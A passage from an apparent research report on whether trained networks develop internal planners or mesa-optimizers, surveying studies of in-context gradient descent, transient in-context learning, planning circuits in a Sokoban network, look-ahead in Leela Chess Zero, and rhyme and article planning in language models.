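The evidence is strongest for the simplest networks. In a single layer of this simplified attention, the trained weights closely matched those von Oswald and colleagues had derived by hand, and the loss settled at the level reached by one step of gradient descent. With six layers, they could describe each head with 16 numbers instead of 3,200. The deeper networks apparently also rescaled the data between steps, which makes gradient descent converge faster. Standard transformers with three and seven layers predicted about as well as three and seven steps of gradient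 descent with this rescaling. That comparison is less direct, because different algorithms can have similar errors, but the researchers also found, using probes, that the next item became easier to read from the activations with each layer.

All of this evidence comes from artificial sequences, and the result also depends on training conditions. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) gives a sufficient condition for a one-layer linear transformer to learn gradient descent. When the condition fails, the trained network generally does something other than plain gradient descent.

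### Whether this counts as a mesa-optimizer

Von Oswald and colleagues call the learned process a mesa-optimizer. Critics object that Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires an explicitly represented objective. The attention layers contain no description of squared error that one could replace with absolute error. They compute one particular function, which happens to equal a gradient step on squared error. If that were enough to make something an optimizer, one could call any program an optimizer by choosing an objective that its output maximizes.

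However, gradient descent on a fixed objective is still an iterative search for a better Φ, and it isn't clear how easy the objective must be to change. For instance, switching a network between squared and absolute error might take a change to one weight or to half its weights. There may be no sharp boundary between replacing the objective and building a different circuit.

Another objection is that the learned gradient descent only improves the fit to the earlier items. It doesn't predict what its outputs will cause or choose among them by their effects, so it gives little direct evidence about AI systems that pursue goals in the world. The 2019 definition doesn't require an optimizer to do this, but this report's definition of a planner does. The process adjusts one estimate without representing alternative actions or future outcomes, so it is not a planner.

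When the task rewarded it, training found an iterative optimization process that runs within a forward pass. This weakens one argument against planners, that such a process would need too many resources for training to find it. The seven-layer networks managed the equivalent of about seven steps, which also shows how tightly depth limits the process.

### In-context learning that fades

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that a network that has learned to infer rules from its prompt may later stop doing so. They trained 12-layer transformers on sequences of eight images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a ninth image whose label the network had to predict. Three of the eight images showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could copy their label. But every character kept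 the same label throughout training, so the network could also memorise the labels.

Singh and colleagues tested which strategy a network was using by giving it sequences whose labels they had randomly replaced with 0 and 1. Memorised labels don't help on these sequences, and guessing gives 50% accuracy. Accuracy rose well above 50%, then fell again as training continued, even though the training loss kept going down. An earlier experiment with the same settings stopped after 500,000 steps, too early to show the decline. Most of the new runs lasted up to 50 million steps.

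This is roughly the opposite of grokking, because a more specialised strategy replaced a more general one. It also resembles the overtrained rats, whose planning gave way to habit. Singh and colleagues suggest that the prompt never provides a perfect match. Attention puts a little weight on the wrong images, so a network that relies on the prompt stays slightly less confident than one that has memorised the labels. With cross-entropy loss, even a small difference in confidence keeps producing a gradient.

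Several changes made in-context learning last longer. More characters helped, probably because each one came up less often and was harder to memorise. With 256,000 image-label pairs, 12,800 characters with 20 images each preserved in-context learning better than 1,600 characters with 160 images each. Wider networks also kept it longer. Width did not consistently help networks that could only use in-context learning, so Singh and colleagues think it reduced competition for space in the residual stream. Larger embeddings similarly let more frequencies survive in modular addition. Adding layers had no consistent effect on how long in-context learning lasted.

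Uneven data had a more complicated effect. In one experiment, the frequency of the xth most common character was proportional to x^(−α). With 1,600 characters, the most common one would make up about 13% of the examples at α = 1 and about 61% at α = 2. In-context learning appeared later and faded slowly at α = 1. It never appeared at α = 2, apparently because a few very common characters made memorisation too easy.

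Weight decay had the largest effect. At moderate strengths, in-context learning persisted for as long as Singh and colleagues trained the networks, and memorisation faded instead. They conclude that in-context learning requires a smaller weight norm. Varma and colleagues offer the same explanation, which would make this a second case of weight decay favouring an efficient general circuit. But when the decay was too strong, in-context learning faded and memorisation didn't replace it. Applying decay only to the attention layers didn't prevent the fading, while applying it only to the feed-forward blocks or the image encoder reduced the fading. This fits the idea that the network stores memorised labels mainly outside the attention layers.

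### Strategies that share a layer

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, that the two strategies also help each other. They reproduced the fading in a transformer with two attention layers and no feed-forward blocks. Each sequence contained two labelled images and a third to classify, drawn from 12,800 characters.

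Singh and colleagues found that the network's final strategy was to use memorised associations to choose between the labels in the prompt. They call this context-constrained in-weights learning; "label recall" is a shorter name. When the right label was present but attached to the wrong image, the network chose it over the other label 98.7% of the time. When the right label was missing from the prompt, the network produced it only 0.08% of the time, compared with about 0.008% for guessing, which showed that the strategy was not pure memorisation.

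In-context learning in this network takes two steps. Heads in layer 1 copy each image's information onto the label that follows it. Heads in layer 2 then find the label whose copied image matches the new one, and output that label. When label recall takes over, the layer 2 heads keep matching and copying, but the layer 1 heads attend to the label itself instead of the preceding image. The layer 1 heads probably turn each label into a typical image of its character, although Singh and colleagues could not verify this directly.

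Singh and colleagues tested this by combining weights from different stages of training. After an initial phase, replacing layer 2 with its final version hardly changed the network's behaviour. When they froze layer 1 and the embeddings partway through training, the network kept the balance between the strategies it had then. So the strategies competed for layer 1 and shared layer 2. Ablating layer 2 would disable both, and each would appear to have a control share close to 100%.

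The shared layer also explains why in-context learning appears at all. When the labels changed from sequence to sequence, so only in-context learning could work, a new network learned very slowly. It learned quickly if it started with a frozen copy of layer 2 taken from the end of training in a network that used label recall. Even a layer 2 from a network trained only on sequences requiring label recall could help, but only if it was taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training. Any earlier, the layer was too undeveloped to help, and after that it was probably too specialised.

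Singh and colleagues summarise the interaction in a small model with four lists of trainable numbers:

L = (E_context + μ) · E_recall + α‖a‖²‖d‖²

E_context is the error of the in-context strategy, which needs a, b and c. E_recall is the error of label recall, which needs d, b and c. The shared parts b and c represent layer 2, while a and d represent the two uses of layer 1. The last term penalizes the network for having both a and d. Because a has 20 numbers and d has 160, a forms faster.

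Once the in-context strategy is perfect, E_context is zero and the first term is μE_recall, so μ measures how far the strategy falls short of removing the error. If μ is above zero, the remaining error trains d, and as d grows the last term pushes a back to zero, so in-context learning appears and then fades. If μ is zero, no error is left to train d, which is called gradient starvation, and the faster strategy remains permanently.

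Under the model, in-context learning should last if the labelled image in the prompt is identical to the new one, rather than another drawing of the same character, because matching them would be easier and μ should be close to zero. With this change, in-context learning persisted in the two-layer network. It also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer network, though fading there is slower and training may have been too short to rule it out. The two-layer results also depend on some details of the design. In-context learning did not appear with two other common ways of encoding position, and some networks with feed-forward blocks lost it and later regained it.

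### Conditions for a lasting general circuit

The general circuit came second in grokking and lasted, but came first in the image experiments and usually faded. So the order in which circuits appear does not determine which one wins. The conditions that did matter have rough counterparts for a planner:

| Condition | Effect on the general circuit | Counterpart for a planner |
|---|---|---|
| Many different examples or characters | Favoured it in both cases | Many kinds of situation that need different heuristics |
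| Moderate weight decay | Favoured it in both cases | Weight decay, if the planner needs less norm than the heuristics |
| Further training on a small subset | Removed it in grokking | Fine-tuning on a narrow range of situations |
| A slightly higher loss than the specialised circuit | Removed it in the image experiments | Small errors in the planner's predictions |
| A few very common characters | Prevented it from forming | A few situations that make up most of the training data |
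| Parts shared with the specialised circuit | Helped it to form | A world model that heuristics have already built |

The strength of weight decay mattered in the image experiments but hardly affected the outcome in grokking. This may be because both circuits in grokking could fit the training data equally well, so even weak decay eventually determined which one won. In the image experiments, in-context learning left slightly more error than label recall, so the decay had to be strong enough to outweigh that difference. A planner would probably be closer to in-context learning, because its errors build up over the steps of a prediction. Even if the planner needed a smaller weight norm, heuristics could therefore still win in familiar situations if weight decay was weak.

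The comparison with planning is limited because both circuits in these experiments could answer every training example. That makes a complete takeover more likely than it would be between a planner and its heuristics. Large language models also combine in-context learning with a great deal of memorised information. In their 2023 experiments, Singh and colleagues could make either strategy last, but they had to stop training early to keep both.

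## How much of a game-playing network is used for planning

Game-playing networks provide more direct evidence about planners than those experiments do, because researchers have found components in them that represent future moves and affect the move the network makes. For one network, which plays Sokoban, they have described the planner in enough detail to estimate how much of the network it takes up. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid and onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable.

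### A network that runs three times per move

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used a 2019 design for the network and trained it by reinforcement learning on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes. The network gained 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and it lost 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. It had no simulator for trying out moves and no built-in search, so any ability to look ahead had to develop in its 1.29 million parameters.

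The network has three recurrent layers. Each layer's state has 32 channels, each a grid with one number for every square of the board. Before each move, the network makes three passes, called ticks, through all three layers, so a signal can pass through nine layers before the network chooses a move. Because the layers keep their state between moves, unfinished computation continues on the next move. Small tables of weights called kernels update each square from its own value and those of its neighbours. The same kernels apply everywhere on the board.

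### How the network builds a plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* explains much of what happens in those nine layers. Many of the channels are path channels, which hold the plan. For instance, strong activation on a square in a "box right" channel means the network will push a box right from that square. Researchers can read the planned route directly from these channels without training a probe.

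Suppose a box is in column 2 of a row and its target is in column 6. The first kernels detect both and activate "box right" at columns 2 and 5, where the first and last pushes start. Other kernels then extend the path one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. One extension in each direction fills columns 3 and 4 and completes the plan. Separate kernels continue a path around a corner by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. Their weights are smaller, so the network plans turns mainly when a straight path won't work.

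The kernels that extend a path also help remove bad ones. A wall produces negative activation, which stops the path from running through it. The kernels can carry this negative activation back along the path, square by square, until the last few steps disappear and another route can form. To test this, the researchers found squares where a plan had suddenly weakened next to a square with negative activation, and made the negative value positive. The plan then survived in 85.1% of cases in the channels for distant moves and 48.9% in the channels for imminent ones.

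The separate channels for distant moves help when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. The network stores the second push in a long-term channel until it has made the first push, then copies the second into a short-term channel.

If two routes remain, a winner-takes-all step selects one. On each square, the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another, so soon only the most active direction stays active. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but only the slightly stronger one remained active after a couple of moves. When the researchers removed the kernels that connect the two directions, both routes stayed active.

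In this step, possible moves compete within a single game, while the network's weights stay fixed. The circuit for the losing direction remains intact and may win on the next square. The winner-take-all competition that would let a planner displace heuristics is between circuits during training, and finding this step is not evidence that such competition occurs.

### Whether the network selects by a goal

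Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that the network did not search. They had looked for a representation of how good each plan was and found none, and the number of extra steps the network needed for a level did not match the number of positions that A\* had to examine. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* later reported that competing routes are active at the same time and that a mechanism picks one, which is much of what they had been looking for. The network therefore represents alternative futures and selects among them, as a planner must, but it compares pieces of routes without listing complete ones.

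The network selects routes by a slightly different criterion from the one training rewarded. Every step reduces the reward by 0.1, so the network should prefer the shorter of two routes. The researchers gave it a level with a 13-step route and a 7-step route and set its state so that each route was two squares short of completion. It chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares to go and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter. The network seems to take whichever route connects first, which in ordinary play is usually the shorter one because every route grows at about the same speed.

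The network sometimes switches between boxes partway through, which saves walking, but the researchers could not say what triggers the switch. Moving the player by one square can also change the network's plan for no apparent reason.

### Counting the channels

The researchers inspected all 96 channels and labelled most of them:

| What the channels represent | Channels | Share of the 96 |
|---|---|---|
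| Paths of boxes | 20 | 21% |
| Paths of the player | 10 | 10% |
| Paths in several directions combined | 29 | 30% |
| The next move | 8 | 8% |
| Positions of targets, boxes and the player | 8 | 8% |
| No clear meaning | 21 | 22% |

The first three groups are the 59 path channels, which give the planner a resource share of 61% of the channels. Another 16 have identifiable roles in supporting the plan or carrying it out, and the remaining 21 are unexplained. Including the 8 next-move channels, which turn the plan into an action, would raise the planner's share to 70%.

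Some of the labels are uncertain. The researchers tried to predict each channel's activations from the current board and the moves the network went on to make. Their predictions had an average correlation with the real activations of 66% for the box channels but only 48% for the combined channels, not much better than the 40% for channels with no label. A strict count might include only the 30 channels with a clear direction, or 31%. An automatic method that looked for channels of that kind, including those for the next move, found 38 in this network and 28 to 36 in four others trained from different starting weights. Training seems to produce a planner of roughly the same size each time.

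The share of parameters is smaller. About 0.8 million of the 1.29 million parameters are in the readout, which turns the last layer's state into a move. If the path channels account for 61% of the remaining 0.49 million or so, they use 0.3 million parameters, or 23% of the network. But most of the readout may be unnecessary, since a replacement with 135 parameters chose the same move 77.9% of the time.

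The planner's share is back to about 61% when measured by multiplications, because the readout adds very few. The readout runs once per move, while nearly all the other weights run on 100 squares in each of three ticks. The layers therefore use roughly 150 million multiplications and the readout 0.8 million.

These figures also depend on the network's design. A kernel can move information only one square at a time, so a plan spreads faster if several layers have channels for the same direction. The researchers think this is one reason the network has so many of these channels. A design that could send information across the whole board at once might need fewer channels for the same planning.

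The world model is less of a problem here than in the invented network with 100 million parameters, because much of it is inside the planner. The kernels that extend a path also encode where a box ends up after a push. A heuristic could still use the path channels, and some of what the kernels encode, such as a preference for going straight, is itself a heuristic. But the inspection found no large, separate set of heuristics. If one exists, it must be in the 21 unlabelled channels, in the readout, or mixed in with the plan.

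### What happens when researchers remove or change the plan

To estimate the planner's share of control, the researchers erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier moves and let the network recompute those channels from a single observation. The network then solved 57.6% fewer levels of medium difficulty. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced the number solved by 10.5%. Because there are more path channels, the researchers also tested a random 37 of them. This reduced the number solved by 41.3%, about four times the reduction from the 37 other channels.

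The control share of about 58% could be too low, because the network kept whatever planning it could do in nine layers. The comparison with the other channels also favours the planner. A heuristic that reacts to the current board doesn't need to store anything between moves, so erasing stored activations would barely affect it. The experiment shows that the network depends heavily on a plan it carries from move to move, but it is a poor measure of how much the network depends on heuristics.

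Other experiments replaced the plan with a different one. Taufeeque and colleagues used probes that predicted which way a box or the player would move, and altered the activations until the probe predicted another direction. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own network of the same design and built levels with a short solution and a long one. They then altered one layer at a time to try to make the network plan and carry out the long solution.

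| Experiment | What the researchers changed | How often the network followed the new plan |
|---|---|---|
| *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* | Box channels | 86.3% |
| *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* | Player channels | 53.2% |
| Taufeeque and colleagues | Activations found by the box probe | 82.5% |
| Taufeeque and colleagues | Activations found by the player probe | 20.7% |
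| Bush and colleagues | Planned box route | 56.2% to 80.6%, depending on the layer |
| Bush and colleagues | Planned player route | 90.1% to 98.8%, depending on the layer |

When Bush and colleagues used random directions of similar size, they succeeded in 4% to 34% of cases, so most of the effect comes from the direction of the change rather than its size. In the first two studies, changing the plan for the boxes generally works better than changing the plan for the player, apparently because the player's path matters only when the player isn't pushing a box. In the levels Bush and colleagues built to test the player's route, all the boxes were at the far end, so the player had to walk a long way before reaching them.

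The figures for Taufeeque and colleagues count a success if the network could be moved in any of the three alternative directions. When one direction was chosen in advance, the box probe succeeded in only 49.3% of cases. The network often did not make a push that would trap a box against a wall. Something outside the edited plan, perhaps a heuristic for avoiding traps, may be able to override it. Taufeeque and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation, that they edited only one square and the rest of the board still held the old plan.

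These percentages measure what a new plan can make the network do, not what the network loses without one, so none of them is a control share. For example, changing the next-move channels succeeds in about 99% of cases, but so would changing any channels next to the output, whether a planner or a set of heuristics filled them. The results for the box channels are more informative because those channels hold moves that may be dozens of steps away.

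Together, the experiments are fairly strong evidence that planning dominates this network's play on levels of medium difficulty. They provide less evidence about whether planning became dominant by displacing heuristics.

### When the planner formed

Copies of the network saved during training show that the winner-takes-all step appeared early. For the first 10 million steps, the kernels between directions were close to zero. By 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training, each direction reinforced itself and suppressed the others. The kernels kept growing for the rest of the two billion steps, but the pattern stayed the same.

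Bush and colleagues tested their own network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. They measured how accurately probes could read its plan, and how many more levels it solved when it had to stand still for five steps before moving, which gave it 15 extra ticks to compute. The two measurements rose together. The plan also became more accurate over the extra ticks, so the network was using them to improve it.

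In the network that Taufeeque and colleagues trained, most of the benefit of extra time appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. The benefit rose a little further until about 200 million steps, then stayed level on hard puzzles and slowly declined on medium ones.

The decline looks like amortisation, or like the rats' shift from planning to habit. If the network had learned to recognise medium levels and respond directly, extra planning time would help less on those levels but would still be needed on hard ones. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest a slightly different explanation, that the network developed better heuristics for when to think.

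The gain from extra time could also have shrunk because the network had fewer failures left to prevent. It solved 47.9% of medium levels after 100 million steps of training and 76.6% at the end. At the end of training, six extra steps raised the figure from 76.6% to 81.3%, preventing about a fifth of the remaining failures. Preventing the same fifth at 100 million steps would have added about 10 percentage points, so the gain could have halved without planning becoming any less important. On hard levels, six extra steps raised the finished network's figure from 42.8% to 49.7%, preventing only about an eighth of the failures. By this measure, the finished network still gets more from extra time on medium levels than on hard ones.

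The network also learned to take extra time to plan. It sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, mostly in the first five steps of a level. While it circles, its plan grows by 2.03 squares per step, compared with 1.37 at similar moments in other games. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced it to wait six steps before moving, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. If a network already pauses when it needs to, forcing it to pause helps less, even though it plans as much as before.

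Walking in circles can increase the expected reward. Each step subtracts 0.1 and finishing adds 10, so an extra step is worthwhile if it raises the chance of finishing by more than one percentage point, ignoring the other rewards and the lower weight that training gives to later ones. Keramati and colleagues proposed much the same trade-off for rats at a fork in a maze. Here, delaying the next push gives planning a larger share of the computing steps, and this behavior survives training because it improves the score.

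The fading benefit is weak evidence for amortisation. The kernels that choose between moves kept getting stronger throughout training, which would be odd if heuristics were replacing the planner. A better test would be to erase the path channels in copies of the network saved at different stages of training. If heuristics were taking over medium levels, the erasure should hurt performance on those levels less in later copies.

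### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a much larger network that plays a much harder game. It is part of a chess engine with a conventional tree search, but researchers usually study the network alone, which chooses a move in a single forward pass. The version they have studied most is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token.

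The chess-playing network studied in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) was trained to amortise search by predicting the results of tree searches that an earlier version of the engine had run. The paper presents evidence that the network relies at least partly on learned look-ahead, rather than only on a huge collection of heuristics.

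They began with 900,000 chess puzzles, each with one winning first move and a known best line of play. They discarded the puzzles that a weaker version of Leela could solve, since heuristics might be enough for those, and the ones that Leela itself got wrong. About 22,500 were left. They counted each player's turn as a move, so the player solving the puzzle makes the first and third moves of a line, and the opponent makes the second.

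For activation patching, Jenner and colleagues needed a second version of each position. They made many small random changes, such as adding or removing one piece, and kept those that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. Such a change probably matters for a reason that simple heuristics miss. They then copied activations from the changed position into a run on the original, one square and one layer at a time, and recorded how far the log odds of the right move fell. (The log odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p).)

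The square where the third move would land was unusually important. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. When Jenner and colleagues excluded that square, the landing square of the first move and the square that had been changed, patching the most important of the other 61 squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average. In later layers the effect moved to the landing square of the first move, where the network needs the information to make its choice.

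An attention head in layer 12 appears to carry much of the information from the third move's landing square to the first's. The head has 64 × 64, or 4,096, attention weights, one for each pair of squares. Setting the weight that links those two landing squares to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Removing the other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. The whole network has about 1.5 million such weights.

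Other heads seem to work out what the third move would lead to. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads, out of 360, whose attention follows the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. They blocked information from the third move's landing square only in the heads for the piece that moved, such as the rook heads for a rook move. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer lines, while blocking the heads for other pieces did little. A probe could identify the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in a network with random weights.

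The 78 heads make up 22% of the total, but that figure is not a reliable measure of how much of the network is used for planning. These heads probably also do simpler jobs, such as detecting which pieces are under attack, and other heads may contribute to look-ahead without following one kind of piece. The evidence that look-ahead controls the network's choice of move is better, but it comes from 22,500 selected puzzles, 2.5% of the original set. The results are consistent with look-ahead mattering in most chess positions or in only a small minority of them.

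### Look-ahead without reliable search

Jenner and colleagues tested only the best line of play in each puzzle. They note that they did not test whether Leela compares that line with others.

Later work gives some reason to doubt that the comparison, if there is one, decides the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would choose if it stopped after each layer. Its choices shift from greedy captures in the early layers to checks and then to more positional moves in later ones. Playing strength rises quickly at first, then hardly changes through the middle layers, and rises steeply from about layer 11.

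Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if the winning move appeared at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. About 46% of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two. A program that searched even slightly ahead and chose its move by the result would not miss a forced mate.

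The look-ahead still worked on the forgotten puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on them, the landing square of the third move was again unusually important, and a probe could read that move with up to 79% accuracy. They also tested additional look-ahead heads that *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) had identified. In one group of forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first just before the last layer. Cutting the single attention weight in layer 12 displaced it from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles.

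In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the final attention step, so the last layer's feed-forward block must have changed the answer. The right move usually involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases the network replaced it with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe moves. To test this, they altered the activations in layer 13 to make the opponent's threats influence the network's choice less, and it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

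That result is less clear than it looks. With the same change, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had got right before, so the change did more than recover solutions the network already had. Chess puzzles tend to reward bold moves, so a network that plays more boldly will solve more of them, whatever made it cautious before. The network also failed 129 puzzles that it had solved before the change, while gaining 519. Still, random changes of the same size helped much less, and the place in the network where the answer changes fits the explanation well.

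The training targets for these positions would not have favored caution. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the tree search that produces the targets, it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the right move. The training data had probably never included such positions, and in most positions it did include, the safe move was presumably better. On puzzles that the network solves, the last layer makes the engine's search more efficient.

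In a forgotten puzzle, the look-ahead circuit uses its full share of the network's resources but has no control over the final move, so its two shares differ. This also reverses the order of control in *Value Formation*, because the heuristics come last and can override the planner's answer. Such cases are uncommon. The network solved 88.6% of a general set of 10,000 puzzles, and the reported recovery rates imply that about 450 were forgotten puzzles, which is 4.5% of the set and roughly two-fifths of the failures.

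### Games that reward planning

Researchers chose Sokoban and chess because planning helps in both, then chose positions where it helps most. Some mistakes in Sokoban cannot be undone, and the control share of 58% comes from levels that were difficult for earlier networks. Jenner and colleagues removed the chess puzzles that a weaker network could solve, and warn that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly.

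Even within Sokoban, how much planning helps depends heavily on the mix of levels. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a smaller network with one layer and one tick per move, which plans only a short way ahead. It solved 89.4% of ordinary levels, 28.1% of medium ones and 7.8% of hard ones, while the full network solved 99.3%, 76.6% and 42.8%. The full network's advantage on ordinary levels is only about 10 percentage points, so a control share measured on those levels could be much lower than 58%.

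Architecture also matters. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a non-recurrent network with 3.07 million parameters, more than twice as many as the recurrent one. It also represented its future moves, but it had to plan afresh on every move and could not use extra time to improve its plan. It solved 97.9% of ordinary levels but only 26.2% of hard ones. The recurrent network can loop, and its channels match the board square for square. These features make it easy for the network to learn to store a route and for researchers to find it.

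The planner in a small Sokoban network occupies 61% of the channels. That share is likely near the upper end of what training produces, because a network that has to do many other things, most of which require little planning, would probably use a smaller share of its channels for a planner.

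## How much of a language model is used for planning

Planning should take up a smaller share of a language model than of a Sokoban network. The Sokoban network learns a single game that suits planning, while a language model learns to predict every token in an enormous range of text, and looking ahead probably helps very little with many of those tokens. The share is also harder to measure in a language model, which has nothing like the Sokoban network's path channels. Much of the detailed evidence comes from rhyming verse, where the last word of a line has to rhyme with the line before, so it helps to choose that word before starting the line.

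### A rhyme chosen before the line

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line before looking for a rhyme.

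To see what happened inside the model, they used a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's feed-forward blocks with features that are easier to interpret. It had 30 million features, few of them active on any one input. They traced which features strengthened which others, then tested these connections by changing features in the original model.

The important activity was on the newline token between the two lines, before the model had written any of the second. Features for the sound of "grab it" were active there and strengthened features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. When they injected a feature for "green", the line could end in "green", which doesn't rhyme. The same change had no effect at any other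 token. The "rabbit" features also made the word "like" more probable, through features that are active before comparisons.

This is close to planning in the full sense, because two possible endings were active at once and the stronger one shaped the line. The reason "rabbit" was stronger is less clear. The model may have compared how well the two words would complete the couplet, or the word "carrot" in the first line may have activated "rabbit" by association alone.

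In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" produced a line ending in the injected word 70% of the time. Like the figures for replaced routes in Sokoban, this percentage is not a control share. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed these features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan. They say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, so their published examples are a favourable selection.

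### Rhymes in open models

In *What's the plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues used a simpler method on 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations at the end of lines that rhyme with one sound, did the same for another sound, and added the difference to the activations at a single token of a new couplet. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they produced the correct rhyme without this change.

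Maar and colleagues also checked whether the words before the rhyme had changed to suit it. They took the second line on its own, removed its last word and had the model supply another. If the model had chosen the earlier words to lead up to "light", words that rhyme with "light" should come up more often than chance, even with nothing to indicate that a rhyme was wanted. Rhyming words did come up more often than chance in all 23 models.

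Changing the activations at the last word of the first line had an effect in all the models, usually in the lower layers, but this may not be evidence of planning. The model gets the sound it has to match from that word, so the change may give it a different sound to match. The rhyme would then change whether or not the model had planned anything by that point. Changing the activations at the newline is a better test, since a newline has no sound of its own. This had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

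*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* found less planning in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Steering the two largest models towards a new rhyme worked in about 40% of couplets, a respectable rate given that they rhymed correctly only about 60% of the time at best. But the words before the rhyme did not seem to lead to it. With steering still on, the models reached the new rhyme equally often whether they had written the opening with or without steering.

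The circuits in these models look like the improvisation that Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find in Claude. The model writes most of the line with little planning. Near the end, features that signal an upcoming line break direct attention back to the first line, and the model retrieves the sound it has to match. When the researchers strengthened those features early in the line, models with more than 0.6 billion parameters produced the rhyme more than two words too early.

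The two studies disagree partly because one test is more sensitive than the other. Maar and colleagues count any above-chance tendency towards the rhyme as planning, and a few suitable words could produce that tendency. Planning increases with model size on both tests. All the models tested are much smaller than the leading models of 2026.

### The choice between "a" and "an"

An easier task shows more clearly when planning matters. The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant", but a model can reliably choose "an" only if it has already settled on "accountant". *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports that Qwen-3 14B chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest models always chose "a".

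In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active before the article and strengthened other features that favour "an". Setting the planning features to zero made the right article less probable when it was "an", but made almost no difference when it was "a". "A" is much more common in English, so a rule that favours it gets the "a" cases right without planning.

Of the 458 descriptions in the test set, 105 needed "an". Even if removing the plan had made the model get all of those wrong, it would have lost at most 23% of its correct articles. The planning features also accounted for only a modest part of the influence on the output, even when the model correctly chose "an". The researchers were not surprised, since much of the computation probably establishes that an article should come next, whether "a" or "an".

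This is the division of labour that gradient starvation would produce, with the plan learning mainly from the exceptions to the rule.

Smaller models often had the necessary knowledge but didn't use it in time. In a similar task, they had to complete a sentence about how many animals remained. The weakest wrote things like "there are 1 dog", with the right number after the wrong verb. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters performed between the weakest and the strongest. When they chose the wrong article ("a" or "an"), few planning features were active, and making those features five times as strong greatly improved their choices.

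The 14-billion-parameter model planned for articles but hardly at all for couplets. The paper concludes that models develop separate planning circuits for the tasks where planning reduces the loss enough to be worth learning. Maar and colleagues likewise found that the attention heads that carry a rhyme contribute little when the model answers questions.

These models seem to need new connections for each kind of planning, which is a problem for the handover argument, in which a planner spreads easily once it exists. They do reuse the representation of the planned word. The "accountant" features are the ones the model uses for accountants generally, so planning adds little to the network beyond the links from those features to the words that should come before "accountant".

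### Heads, features and layers

A few experiments give rough estimates of how much of a model one kind of planning uses. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues identified two attention heads that carry the rhyme from the end of the first line to the second. They ran the model without steering and replaced only these heads' activations with those from a steered run.

One couplet began with a line ending in "brick". The model preferred to finish its second line with "every trick", and steering made it prefer "sun and rain". The difference between the logits for the two endings was −2.6 without steering and 5.48 with it. With only the two heads changed, it was 4.61. The share of the steering effect they recovered was therefore

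(4.61 + 2.6) / (5.48 + 2.6) ≈ 89%

Across four couplets, the figure ranged from 59% to 93%. The two heads make up about 0.3% of the model's more than 600 heads. But they only carry the rhyme, which later feed-forward blocks turn into particular words. Counting those blocks would make the planner a good deal larger. The experiment also tests only whether the two heads are sufficient to pass on a new rhyme, not whether they are necessary.

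In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) studied two smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Prolepsis is Jacopin's name for a pattern in which early layers select an answer, attention heads carry it forward, and no later layer corrects it. Jacopin suppressed features for one rhyme, injected a feature for another, and recorded which heads' attention shifted. In Gemma, three of the 208 heads (1.4%) shifted most. In Llama, the important heads varied from prompt to prompt, but five of the 512 (1%) recurred.

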